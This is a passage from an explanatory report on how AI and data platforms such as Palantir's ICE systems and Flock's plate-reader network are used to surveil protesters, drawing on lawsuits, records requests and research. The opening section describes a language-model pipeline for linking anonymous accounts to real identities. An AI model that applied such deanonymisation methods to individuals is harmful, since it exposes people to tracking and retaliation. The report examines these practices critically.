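Those users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also tried the method on interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, as far as the researchers could tell from checking the matches themselves.

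For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a system in which a language model condenses a user's posts into a list of personal details. A similarity search then picks out the most promising candidates, a model compares these more carefully, and the system gives a name only if its confidence score is high enough. They used it to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the required score set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45% of the owners. An older method, which compared attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

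Organisers are especially exposed to this kind of search because they have to keep talking to strangers. Lermen and colleagues also tested whether the system could link two sets of posts by the same people in film discussions on Reddit. With 90% of its matches correct, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A skilled investigator would also have noticed the clues, but a government can now afford to look for them in thousands of accounts.

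It is unclear whether AI has made repression as a whole cheaper. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, notes that human censors in China still decide ambiguous cases that software flags. A Taiwanese institute estimated China's 2019 spending on domestic "stability maintenance" at 1,332 billion yuan, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. That estimate predates today's language models, and Law considers it an open question whether AI has reduced the spending since.

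*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI does most for governments that don't already have a large apparatus of control. China spent decades building its own, with neighbourhood committees and local officials as well as cameras. A government without such a network can now buy important parts of it ready-made, and the paper lists Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the countries whose governments are interested. Elections still decide who governs in these countries, so people there would have something to lose if surveillance weakened their ability to protest.

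### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no government can predict dissent as precisely as the sellers of these systems promise. Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. If the police lower it, they catch more real opponents but also accuse more innocent people, who may turn against the government. Raising it has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software can only change where the errors fall.

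The difficulty is greatest when the people the police want are rare. In a city of one million people where 100 are organising a revolt, a system that is 99% accurate for organisers and for everyone else would flag 99 of the organisers. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 false positives. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be organisers, and the police could not tell which ones.

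A stricter cut-off might flag only one innocent person in 1,000 but miss half the organisers. The list would then contain 50 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people, while the other 50 organisers carried on planning.

The list is still useful to the police. If each name takes an hour to check, about six analysts could check all 10,098 names in a year, whereas checking the whole city in that time would take more than 500. A second test, if it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were entirely unrelated to the first test's, could shorten the list to 98 organisers and about 100 innocent people. But such a test is hard to find, because someone like an organiser's flatmate will look suspicious in location records, phone records and camera footage alike.

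Lermen and colleagues offer some evidence that a system can remain accurate when targets are rare if it names someone only when its confidence is high. They estimated that even if only one anonymous account in 10,000 had a match to be found, their method could find about 9% of those matches, and 90% of the names it gave would be correct. Among a million accounts, that would mean about nine correct names and one wrong one. But they tested the method on only 5,000 accounts that had no match, far too few to tell whether it would make just one mistake in a million. If it wrongly named even one in 5,000, it would produce about 200 wrong names for every nine correct ones.

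The system wrongly flags far fewer people once a crowd has gathered, because the government no longer has to search a whole city for a few hidden opponents. Suppose that phone records place 5,000 people at a banned march, including all 100 organisers. The same 99% accurate system now flags 99 organisers and only 49 others. If the government wants to punish everyone who came, it only has to identify them from images, not predict what they will do. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify a person whose image is already on file, which in a country with a national database of identity photographs means nearly every adult. Mistakes still happen, especially with poor footage.

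So the calibration dilemma is a much better objection to the claim that surveillance can pre-empt protests than to the claim that it can deter people from joining them. A citizen deciding whether to march cares whether the police can find her afterwards, and has little reason to care that they cannot read her intentions in advance.

Even pre-emption may work despite many errors if the government doesn't mind punishing innocent people. In the city of a million, a person who organises has a 99% chance of being flagged, while a person who does nothing has a 1% chance. Arresting everyone flagged would be monstrous, but staying out of politics would still be by far the safer choice. The arrests would anger the 9,999 innocent people and their families. That anger may worry a secure ruler who hopes to govern for decades, but a leader who has just lost an election may only need to get through the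 next few weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI may well make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run.

### Bad data

Predictions also go wrong because people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. They wear masks, leave their phones at home, move to private chats or invent code words that a system trained on older slogans may miss. Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, which gave the censors no words to search for.

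Censorship can make this problem worse for the censor. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang used an experiment and Chinese censorship data to show that AI censors become less accurate as repression increases, because frightened people write less open criticism for the software to learn from. Accuracy fell furthest during political crises, when a government most needs its censors. Yang found that more data did not easily fix the problem, although data from freer countries helped. An earlier article Yang co-wrote, *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, pointed out that repressive governments could use data from democracies in this way. Law therefore suggests that Chinese critics on Western platforms write plainly, so that they don't teach the censors the code words used at home.

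But evading surveillance also makes it harder for protesters to gather a crowd. An organiser who gives up their phone to avoid being tracked is harder for supporters to reach. A code word that only insiders understand will not bring out cautious people who are waiting to see whether others will come. Surveillance can therefore make a march smaller without catching anyone, if it forces organisers to share their plans only with friends.

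Officials distort the data as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials will hide unrest when their superiors reward calm, and exaggerate threats when their superiors reward vigilance. Companies that sell the software also have reason to overstate its reliability. A leader may then see a score that looks precise but is based on a subordinate's guess or lie. This makes the forecast less reliable for a defeated leader judging when it is safe to stay in office. But such errors do little to protect the public, because a leader who wrongly expects no resistance may defy the vote and then have to choose between giving up power and shooting protesters.

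### The panopticon bluff

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which a single guard could see into any cell but the prisoners could not tell when they were being watched, so they would have to behave as if they always were. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments get much of the benefit of AI in the same way, by encouraging people to believe it sees everything. They call this the panopticon bluff.

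In the example of the march, the citizen's decision depends on what she believes her chance of punishment is. If she believes it is 50%, she needs to be 87% sure of success, even if the cameras are broken and the true chance is 2%. If she learns the true chance, she needs to be only 33% sure. If many people learned it at once, they could turn out in a crowd that nobody had expected, including the government, which had taken their silence for support.

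Visible failures can lead to such a discovery. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite this as a case in which people saw that officials could manipulate a supposedly neutral system. The incident damaged the system's reputation for fairness, but it also showed that the manipulation worked. People are more likely to stop believing a bluff when they see that the police cannot find them, and a government can delay that by publicly punishing the few it does find.

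Anastasopoulos and Lian advise democrats to explain repeatedly and publicly what surveillance systems cannot do. This advice is awkward for critics of surveillance, who often have reason to stress how powerful it is. If they exaggerate, people who believe them will need more reason to join a protest.

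## What do Palantir's systems do, and have they been used on protesters?

What Palantir's products can reveal about a protester depends on which records the customer has collected, bought or borrowed from another agency. The company's best-documented work on people inside the United States is for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that finds, detains and deports immigrants. In October 2026, lawyers for four people in Maine filed evidence that a federal agent had used a Palantir system to label people who watched immigration arrests.

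### One record, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an officer photographs the plate of a grey Subaru parked near a demonstration. The car belongs to Nora Bell, a retired nurse, but the photograph records only the plate, place and time.

To get further, the agency has to connect its sources. Suppose it can use the state's vehicle register, driving-licence files, border crossings, its own past cases and a health department's address list. Different offices built these for different purposes, so one has a "DOB" column and another has "birth_date". Engineers tell the software that the two columns mean the same thing. In Palantir's products they also define types of object, such as people, vehicles, addresses and events, and the possible links between them, such as "owns" or "lives at". Palantir calls this set of definitions an ontology.

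The software then has to match records to people. The vehicle register leads from the plate to Nora Bell, born on 14 March 1958. The health list contains an N. Bell with the same birth date but a different address, who may be the same woman. If the list covers a million other people, with birth dates spread over about 25,000 days, roughly 40 of them share hers. If one person in 500 has her surname, the expected number of strangers who match on both is 40/500, or 0.08, so about one search in 12 would also turn up a stranger. If one person in 50 has her surname, the expected number is 0.8. Mistakes therefore mostly affect people with common names. Requiring the full first name to match as well would prevent many of these mistakes, but would miss anyone whose name a clerk had misspelled.

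Once an analyst accepts the match, Bell's file lists two addresses, her car, a trip to Canada and the names of people who have lived with her. The analyst can view these as points on a map or as a web of lines. If Bell has links to 20 people, and each of them has links to 19 others, the web includes 400 people within two steps of her, most of whom have never been near a demonstration.

Software can also rank leads. If the agency wants to visit Bell, the software can score each address by how likely it is to be current. If a score of 80 meant an 80% chance of being right, agents who visited 50 such addresses would go to about ten wrong homes. The agency could also rank people, perhaps by how many demonstrations their cars were near, and someone who parks beside the main square every night would rank near the top.

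Each user's account determines which records they can open, and the software logs their searches. If the officer types "possible agitator" into Bell's file, the next search for her will return that phrase along with her birth date. A border guard who reads it a year later may not know that a parked car prompted it.

### What ICE bought

ICE agents open and manage their cases in a Palantir system called Investigative Case Management (ICM). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes it as the backbone of immigration enforcement, supporting cases through to detention and deportation. According to DHS's privacy assessment, users can also "perform investigative research" in ICM, so it is a tool for searching for information as well as managing cases.

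Palantir once supplied a separate analysis platform, FALCON, to Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that handles criminal cases. According to an internal Palantir account obtained by the technology news site 404 Media, the agency replaced FALCON with its own system in late 2022. From then until early March 2025, ICM was Palantir's only work for that branch. Ending a Palantir contract therefore does not necessarily end the surveillance, because a government can replace the product with its own.

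ICE expanded its relationship with Palantir in April 2025, when it agreed to pay the company about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform to help the agency choose whom to deport, track who leaves the country and manage each case through to removal. That is a small sum for a government to pay to join up records on this scale, and less than 1% of Palantir's revenue for the year.

A newer app, ELITE, shows agents the results on a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address, according to 404 Media's *ELITE*, which is based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony. The name stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Agents use the app to find places where many people they might detain could live. 404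 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* shows that the score uses data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies.

The health department's data include records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January 2026 Medicaid officials improperly gave immigration officials data about millions of people, and ICE passed the data to Palantir, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had since been purged. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that such sharing could discourage immigrant families from seeking treatment, and said it is hard to separate patients by immigration status.

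US law also requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of such systems. Loftus (2026) reported in the Intercept article *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that DHS never published the required assessment for ELITE. ICE also let new recruits see restricted information in the app before they had passed background checks. A privacy assessment alone would not have prevented the Medicaid transfer or the early access, but it would have shown outsiders what data the app was supposed to use and who was supposed to see them.

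All of these accounts of ELITE concern immigrants whom ICE may want to deport, so they are not evidence that agents have used the app on protesters. The evidence about protesters comes from ICM and from the tools that agents carry in the street.

### Faces, phones and posts

Agents need to identify a stranger before they can open a file on them. They can use a license plate if the person came by car. ICE agents also have Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of a face with stored images. IBTimes UK's *ICE Sued After Observers Claim Agents Used Facial Recognition* reports that, according to the complaint in the Maine case, the app can search roughly 200 million images and agents have used it more than 100,000 times. The article attributes all these uses to Maine, but that would be about one use for every 14 residents, so the figure is probably national.

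The best evidence that DHS has used facial recognition at protests is testimony from Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security. He told Congress in June 2026 that the department had used it on people gathered outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, NPR reported in *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026). Police had arrested dozens of people in connection with the protests there, some for allegedly assaulting officers. Identifying an attacker is ordinary police work, but a camera pointed at a crowd captures everyone in it, and Mullin's warning about whom agents would find and arrest began with people who "verbally assault" officers.

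Elsewhere the evidence comes mainly from people who are suing or preparing to sue. *ICE and Palantir*, a page by the law firm Lieff Cabraser about a possible case, reports that within one month ICE agents in and around Minneapolis told at least seven US citizens that the agents were recording them with facial recognition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three observers sued DHS in July 2026 over what they call a secret "Protester Surveillance Policy". In passages quoted by Common Dreams, the plaintiffs allege that agents routinely scanned the faces of members of the public in Chicago, and that agents across the country have used full names to greet observers who had never identified themselves.

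Phone location data can identify people who arrive on foot with their faces covered. ICE has bought a tool called Webloc, which shows where phones have been, and another called Tangles, which monitors social media. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* explains that when an app on a phone loads an advertisement, advertising companies collect the phone's location and sell it to government contractors. A Webloc user can draw a circle around the site of a protest and see where the phones inside it went afterwards. If a phone then spends every night at the same address, its owner probably lives there. The government would need a warrant to get such records from a phone company, but it can buy these without one.

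Karpa writes that ICE is using location data to track protesters, but does not name a protest where this happened. There is therefore better evidence that ICE bought the tool, and that it can track protesters, than that ICE has used it this way. The tool cannot track protesters who leave their phones at home.

### What agents recorded in Maine

On 20 January 2026, DHS sent teams of agents to Maine for an immigration sweep it named Operation Catch of the Day. Residents came out to watch and film. Less than two weeks before the agents' briefing, an agent in Minneapolis had shot and killed a protester, Renee Good, and federal officials then called her a domestic terrorist.

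Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist and one of the Maine observers, was driving to work in a car owned by their spouse, Carly Williams, when they saw masked agents in the road and stopped for a few minutes. Pantos told NPR that they stayed at least ten feet away, spoke to nobody, and saw an agent photographing another observer's license plate. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS called Williams from a blocked number and asked whether anyone else drove her car. He then advised her to tell her spouse not to do that again, because people who did were "getting added to a domestic terrorist watch list". DHS declined to comment on the couple's account.

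Agents used the same threat elsewhere in the state. The Intercept (2026) describes a video, posted on 23 January, in which agents tell a protester they are recording her because "we have a nice little database, and now you're considered a domestic ...". Two days earlier, agents had used their phones to capture the face and license plate of Elinor Hilton, a Portland resident who was filming an operation, according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026).

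Hilton and another observer, Colleen Fagan, sued in February on behalf of everyone in Maine whom agents had treated this way, and Pantos and Williams joined them in April. *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), a page by Protect Democracy, the legal group representing them, sets out four First Amendment claims. Two, made on behalf of the whole group, allege that the government retaliates against observers by collecting and keeping their details, and that this deters lawful speech without serving any compelling interest. The other two concern the threats to the named plaintiffs, including a threat to visit Hilton's home.

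The government replied that the case was about "a few officers" whose "empty threats" broke DHS policy. In March, Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order because the plaintiffs had too little evidence at that stage, Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reported. He could not tell from the record whether the agents had been following a policy or acting on their own.

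The plaintiffs then obtained internal documents and questioned agents under oath. They presented the results on 2 October in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). The motion says that an agent with the initials J.C. telephoned Williams and gave her a label in an investigative database. He tried and failed to create a similar record for Hilton. He also labeled other people who were present when agents confronted Hilton, on the ground that they were "professional protestors".

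*ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) summarises a Wired report that agents compiled extensive dossiers on observers and stored them in ICM, a Palantir database. The public version of the motion blacks out the label, but InternetUA's *ICE могли збирати досьє на протестувальників у базі Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays American press reports, gives it as a threat to law enforcement. The article adds that the files may include photographs and plate numbers.

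J.C. labelled Williams, who owned the car, although Pantos was the one who had stopped to watch.

The label seems to have stayed with Williams when she left Maine. In March the couple drove back from an anniversary trip to Quebec in Pantos's car. A border officer took their phones and keys for about an hour. One of his first questions was about the registration of Williams's car, though they were not driving it. He asked her to describe it and recite its plate number, and seemed to be checking her answers against a screen. Her lawyers say the agent's record caused the stop. They also want the court to address an entry about her in TECS, the database that border officers use. That entry would explain how the officer knew about her car.

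The plaintiffs also obtained messages about agents who led observers back to the observers' own homes, which showed them that the government knew where they lived. When one team reported doing something like this, in words redacted from the public version, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." The official the government chose to testify on its behalf said that agents who do this are acting within their duties, and that threatening to designate someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique. In June, five months after the sweep began, an agent led Hilton to the address on her driving licence and stopped in front of the house.

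The motion is one side's argument and quotes selected testimony. Its evidence from agents covers only two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine, so it can't show how many observers have files. A deputy director had also told agents at the briefing to let people exercise their First Amendment rights. Still, the command centre's reply and the official's testimony are hard to reconcile with the government's earlier account that a few agents broke the rules. According to the motion, the agents received no relevant training and none were disciplined.

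Williams and Pantos have given up observing, while Hilton and Fagan do less of it or take more precautions. Their lawsuit depends partly on showing that the threats harmed them, so the reactions of these four people can't show how common such fear is. But none of them went to prison, and Pantos stopped after one phone call, before the trouble at the border. Observers elsewhere have said that they lost their membership of Global Entry, a scheme that speeds trusted travellers through passport control, and penalties this small are easy to impose on many people.

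### A list that nobody has to keep

A DHS spokesperson called the Maine lawsuit baseless. The department's standard reply to journalists is that there is "NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS", and that it monitors and investigates threats, assaults and obstruction, which are crimes. Todd Lyons, then the acting director of ICE, told Congress in February that there was no database for protesters.

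Lyons was more precise in a letter to members of Congress in April, which Joffe-Block was the first journalist to review. He again denied keeping a database of protesters, and also denied keeping a "separate, standalone database" of people agents had encountered but not arrested. But he wrote that any information collected from such people "is treated as an official government record". He added that at protests involving alleged crimes, ICE had collected biographical and biometric details of people it reasonably believed were involved in violations or directly supporting them.

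The denials and the Maine evidence can both be true. An agency that has combined its records doesn't need a separate list of protesters to find them again, as a police force with paper files would. It can label them in ordinary case files, stored with those of smugglers and fraudsters, and search for the label whenever it wants a list. Whether DHS agents can search for protesters therefore matters more than whether DHS has a database of them.

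Lyons's letter suggests that ICE collects details only where someone may have broken the law. But Kristi Noem, Mullin's predecessor, said in July 2025 that violence against agents included videotaping them during operations. A DHS spokesperson said that posting such videos online was "doxing", which normally means publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment. In December the attorney general, Pam Bondi, issued a memo that listed doxing law enforcement as domestic terrorism. Together, these statements would let an agent suspect a neighbour of terrorism for filming an arrest and posting the video. Scarlet Kim, a lawyer at the ACLU who represents observers in Memphis and Minneapolis, made a similar objection to the letter.

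A memo reported by CNN is another sign that the collection went beyond a few agents in Maine. A DHS official sent it in January to some of the agents assigned to Minneapolis, telling them to gather license plates, identity documents and images of protesters and "agitators".

### Palantir's defence, and who reads the log

Palantir answers its critics partly by saying that elected governments should decide how to use its products. Its technical defence is that customers own and control their data and can limit each user to the records their job requires, and that the software logs what users do.

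These features exist, but how well they work depends on the customer. FALCON and ICM came from the same company and served the same agency, but only ICM suspended accounts when a user's background check expired or the user left the government. FALCON had "no automatic deprovisioning triggers", according to a 2020 email reported by the trade publication Biometric Update. People who had left could in theory still open sensitive files, including biometric identifiers and travel histories. ICE officials acknowledged that this did not fully meet federal security standards, but kept the system running for years. The early access to ELITE suggests that the problem did not end with FALCON.

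Access controls also can't detect a user's motives. If the motion is accurate, J.C. was an agent assigned to the operation, using a system that agents use every day, and he created a record because somebody had stopped a car to watch. A permission check would not have stopped him, because he was allowed to create records.

A log could help catch such misuse, but only if someone reads it. Suppose 10,000 users each make 20 searches a day. An auditor who checked one search a minute for eight hours would get through 480 of the 200,000, or about one in 400. Software could pick out unusual searches for the auditor to examine. But if managers have told whole teams to collect protesters' plates, searches for those plates will not look unusual.

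The value of an audit also depends on whom the auditor works for. In 2024 Palantir extended ICM to ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the agency's own employees. That office is well placed to find an agent who uses it to look up a former girlfriend, but much less likely to act against a practice that an ICE witness has defended under oath.

Outsiders found the problems described here. State attorneys general who were suing the government revealed the transfer of Medicaid data about six months after it began. Palantir said the data had been purged, but that did not help anyone ICE had already used them to locate. In Maine, it took a lawsuit to reveal what J.C. had written. Palantir can fairly reply that digital records made that discovery possible, since an agent's private notebook might never have reached a court. Records that expose observers to the government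 can also show a judge what the government did, but only if a judge orders their release.

The plaintiffs are asking for an order to archive Williams's records, remove the label and stop agents from restoring it without an independent, lawful reason. They also want the court to forbid the threats and visits to their homes, and to bar the government from using against them any details collected because of their lawful activity. Even if they win everything, the archived records would still exist, and a later administration might try to reopen them.

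Such files could be most useful to a government after a disputed election, when it needs to know quickly who organises protests and where they live. Karpa mentions an allegation that an employee of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wanted to use Social Security data to "find evidence of voter fraud and to overturn election results". Many Americans might also accept surveillance of protesters. In late 2022, Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about a hypothetical system combining facial recognition, video and government databases. Even when told it could identify people at an "unauthorized" protest, about 41% approved, with little difference between liberals and conservatives.

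Karpa sees these connected databases as an example of the ratchet effect, and ICE's budget adds to it. In 2025 Congress gave the agency $75 billion that it can spend until September 2029, about eight months after the winner of the next presidential election is due to take office.

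## What do Flock's camera networks do, and who can search them?

Flock Safety's cameras create a new record of every driver who passes, suspect or not, whereas Palantir's customers search records that they or other agencies already hold. A city may buy the cameras to catch car thieves on its own streets, but police in thousands of other places may be able to search the records. In 2025, some officers gave only the word "protest" as their reason for searching.

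### From a passing car to an alert

Flock's roadside cameras send their images to the company's servers, where software reads the plate and describes the vehicle, according to a Flock Safety product sheet. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* explains that the description can include make, colour, a roof rack, decals and bumper stickers, so an officer who knows only part of a plate may still find the car. Some bumper stickers name a candidate or a cause.

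Officers can search for a vehicle that has already passed a camera, or put its plate on a hot list and get an alert the next time a camera reads it. Flock checks plates against national lists of stolen cars and of wanted or missing people, and customers can add their own lists. The sample alerts on the product sheet include one for a suspended student arriving on a campus. Companies can also share hot lists, and the ACLU of South Dakota worries that companies will use them against labour activists.

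Alerts can lead police to the wrong people. In June 2026, four police cars boxed in Joel Feder, a motoring journalist from Plymouth, Minnesota, and his wife. Police had wrongly tracked them through Flock cameras for days, as Feder recounts in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (2026). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replied that an alert is only a lead and that officers should confirm it before acting. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) gave a rate of fewer than nine errors per million alerts, which counts only the errors that people reported.

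Flock sells video cameras, drones, gunshot detectors and AI search software as well as plate readers. It told Fortune (2026) that products other than plate readers bring in more than half of its new revenue. Its FlockOS platform shows all these feeds on one screen, along with video from cameras that Flock does not own. Flock says more than 4,800 cities use FlockOS.

404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a 2025 webinar in which Flock staff taught police how to use FlockOS at a No Kings protest, one of a series of marches against the Trump administration. Caity Peak, a Flock manager and former police officer, showed how a commander could follow a march through a park on live video. She argued that this lets police keep their distance instead of "making it worse" by turning up in person, which could benefit protesters as well.

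Peak then asked the software, in ordinary English, for an alert whenever a car with multicoloured wheels passed any of five plate readers. She also demonstrated Flock Nova, a product that joins plate data to police files and online sources. It displayed a street-racing suspect's name, address, phone number, social media accounts and affiliations.

Flock Safety states in *7-day deletion by default* that its plate readers provide no live video, do not identify who is inside a vehicle and do not track anyone continuously, and that the company does not use facial recognition. All of this can be true of the readers even though Flock's wider platform reveals much more through live video and personal files.

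### 1.6 million searches of one town's cameras

Flock and its critics roughly agree on the size of its network. DeFlock The USA, a campaign site that opposes the cameras, reports in *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) that a researcher's dataset contained 123,638 Flock cameras in service. The company says it has more than 120,000. Its count of places served varies. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) quotes a figure of more than 5,000 communities, while the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network* attributes a figure of more than 6,000 municipalities to the company.

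Flock told the Washington Post that its cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month (*Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The United States has about 285 million registered vehicles, so this averages roughly 70 scans per vehicle per month. Cars in heavily monitored suburbs will be scanned much more often, and some rural cars not at all.

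Pflugerville, a Texas city of about 68,000 people, had 32 of these readers. Sam Aly, a resident, used the state's public information law to find out who had searched them. Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* reports that 459 outside agencies ran nearly 1.6 million searches that included the city's cameras between 16 February and 15 August 2026. Pflugerville's own police ran 5,078, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*. The city said it had authorised only 83 agencies. Fox 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* found that Flock's website listed 78, all in Texas, but at least 865 of the searches came from other states.

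Most of the 459 police forces were presumably searching many places at once, so the total doesn't mean that outsiders took a special interest in Pflugerville. The forces averaged about 3,500 searches each, or 19 a day, and they can hardly have had that many reasons to look for a car in one small city. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that, according to state records, some Texas searches scan more than 7,000 camera networks.

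A broad search, though, finds a driver just as well as a narrow one does. A car that passes one of Pflugerville's 32 cameras can appear in the search results of an officer hundreds of miles away. If the same car passes cameras in the next five towns, the officer sees its route, even though each town recorded only a small part of it.

Pflugerville could not have checked so many searches either, since about 8,800 arrived each day. Nearby Round Rock shares data even more widely. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2026) reports that the city's 43 readers logged more than 676,000 vehicles in a month, and that it shared data with 1,453 agencies, over half of them outside Texas and not all with written agreements.

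A police department can refuse to share its camera data, but only if it knows which sharing features are on. Police in Boulder, Colorado, switched off the "national lookup" feature in June 2025, so agencies in other states could no longer search for particular plates, as the City of Boulder's *Flock Safety* page explains. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that a statewide lookup had been running on 29 of their 30 cameras since installation. More than 250 Californian agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches through it. According to a memo published by the Berkeley Rent Board (2026), Flock had also enabled a nationwide setting without telling the police, which gave federal agencies access in violation of state law.

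### What officers gave as their reasons

Flock logs every search, including the officer's stated reason. Through public records requests, EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It checked the stated reasons for names of protests and activist groups and for related words, and compared the search dates with the dates of demonstrations. EFF found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, including about 20 agencies during the No Kings marches of June and October.

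Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 networks for one Tennessee license plate on the day of a rally about immigration policy, and gave the reason as "protest veh". Police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period, under a heading that mentioned No Kings.

Police ran some of these searches to investigate threats rather than to monitor protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches about a tip that someone planned to harm people at protests, and an Arizona officer was investigating a threat involving rocks. Other searches may have followed thefts or assaults that the officer running the search did not mention. Even including all of these, the searches that EFF found made up fewer than one in 12,000 searches.

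The true number of protest searches could be much higher, because about 20% of all searches, some 2.4 million, were logged with a reason as vague as "investigation" or "suspect". If one in 1,000 of those concerned a protest, that would add 2,400 to the hundreds that EFF found. The logs don't show the real share, which could be larger or zero.

One of EFF's cases comes close to pre-emption. The animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere holds a yearly gathering in California that typically ends in a protest. Participants leave early in the morning and drive across the state to a site the organisers have kept secret. On 27 May 2025, which the group links to that year's event, the California Highway Patrol logged dozens of searches for a "DXE Operation". EFF doesn't report whether police found the site in time, but it is hard to keep a destination secret when cameras record the cars driving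 there.

Police have also searched for immigrants. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes local officers running national searches for ICE. In the year from June 2024, officers searched Denver's data for ICE more than 1,400 times, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. Dallas police logged 17 searches supporting ICE removals in 2025, the Texas news site The Barbed Wire found. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate 'Immigration Protest' With AI-Camera System* reported that Californian police had broken state law by sharing data with agencies in other states, which then searched it for ICE.

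Flock says it has no contract with ICE, but ICE does not need one if a local officer will run the search. Federal agencies have also had direct access. In August 2025, Langley (2025) admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that Flock had run pilots with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and that some of the company's earlier public statements had been inaccurate. Flock later paused the pilots.

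Other searches show that the reason a camera was bought does little to limit how it is used. 404 Media reported that police searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had an abortion in Texas. More than 80 agencies used terms for Romani people in their searches, often without naming any crime, according to EFF research described by Techdirt.

Officers have also used the system for personal reasons. The Post found at least 50 officers who had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing Flock or other plate readers, some to stalk girlfriends and former wives. It later confirmed more than a dozen other cases. In Georgia, prosecutors charged a police chief who had searched a former girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. In some towns, the chief is also responsible for checking other officers' searches.

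### Flagging unusual journeys

All these searches began with an officer looking for something, whereas the Border Patrol uses an algorithm to choose the cars. The algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route, according to *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation (Tau and Burke, 2025). The agency hides some of its own cameras in traffic barrels and also uses plate readers operated by the Drug Enforcement Administration, private companies and local police. For a time it could use at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states.

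When the algorithm flags a car, agents may ask local police to stop it for speeding or a dangling air freshener, so that the driver never learns the real reason. In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. They searched the car, held Schott for more than an hour and found nothing, which one deputy said happens "nine times out of 10".

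A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband in 85% of cases once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successes based on driving patterns alone. Without published figures on stops and seizures, an outsider can't tell which experience was typical.

Tau and Burke describe a hunt for smugglers and report no case in which the Border Patrol used the algorithm on protesters. But the algorithm could also find protesters. A government that expected a march on the capital could look for cars that left distant cities the evening before and converged on the same roads. That search would also flag football supporters and wedding guests, so the calibration dilemma applies here too.

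### Flock's safeguards

Flock usually answers that local communities decide how long to keep data, whom to share it with and which offences justify a search. Flock announced stricter rules about a week after the Post's report in August 2026. By the end of the year, it will require a case number for every police search except in emergencies, and it will use software called Audit Assistance to review every customer's searches for abnormal activity. Flock will suspend users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has checked them. Customers can also block outside searches made for particular purposes, such as immigration enforcement.

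The ACLU (2026) doubts that these rules will work, because officers evaded earlier ones. When Flock tried to block searches that state laws forbid, officers found that the system would accept "hehehe" as a reason. A case number should be harder to invent, since someone can look up the case, but it shows only that a case exists, and officers ordered to investigate a march will have a number to enter.

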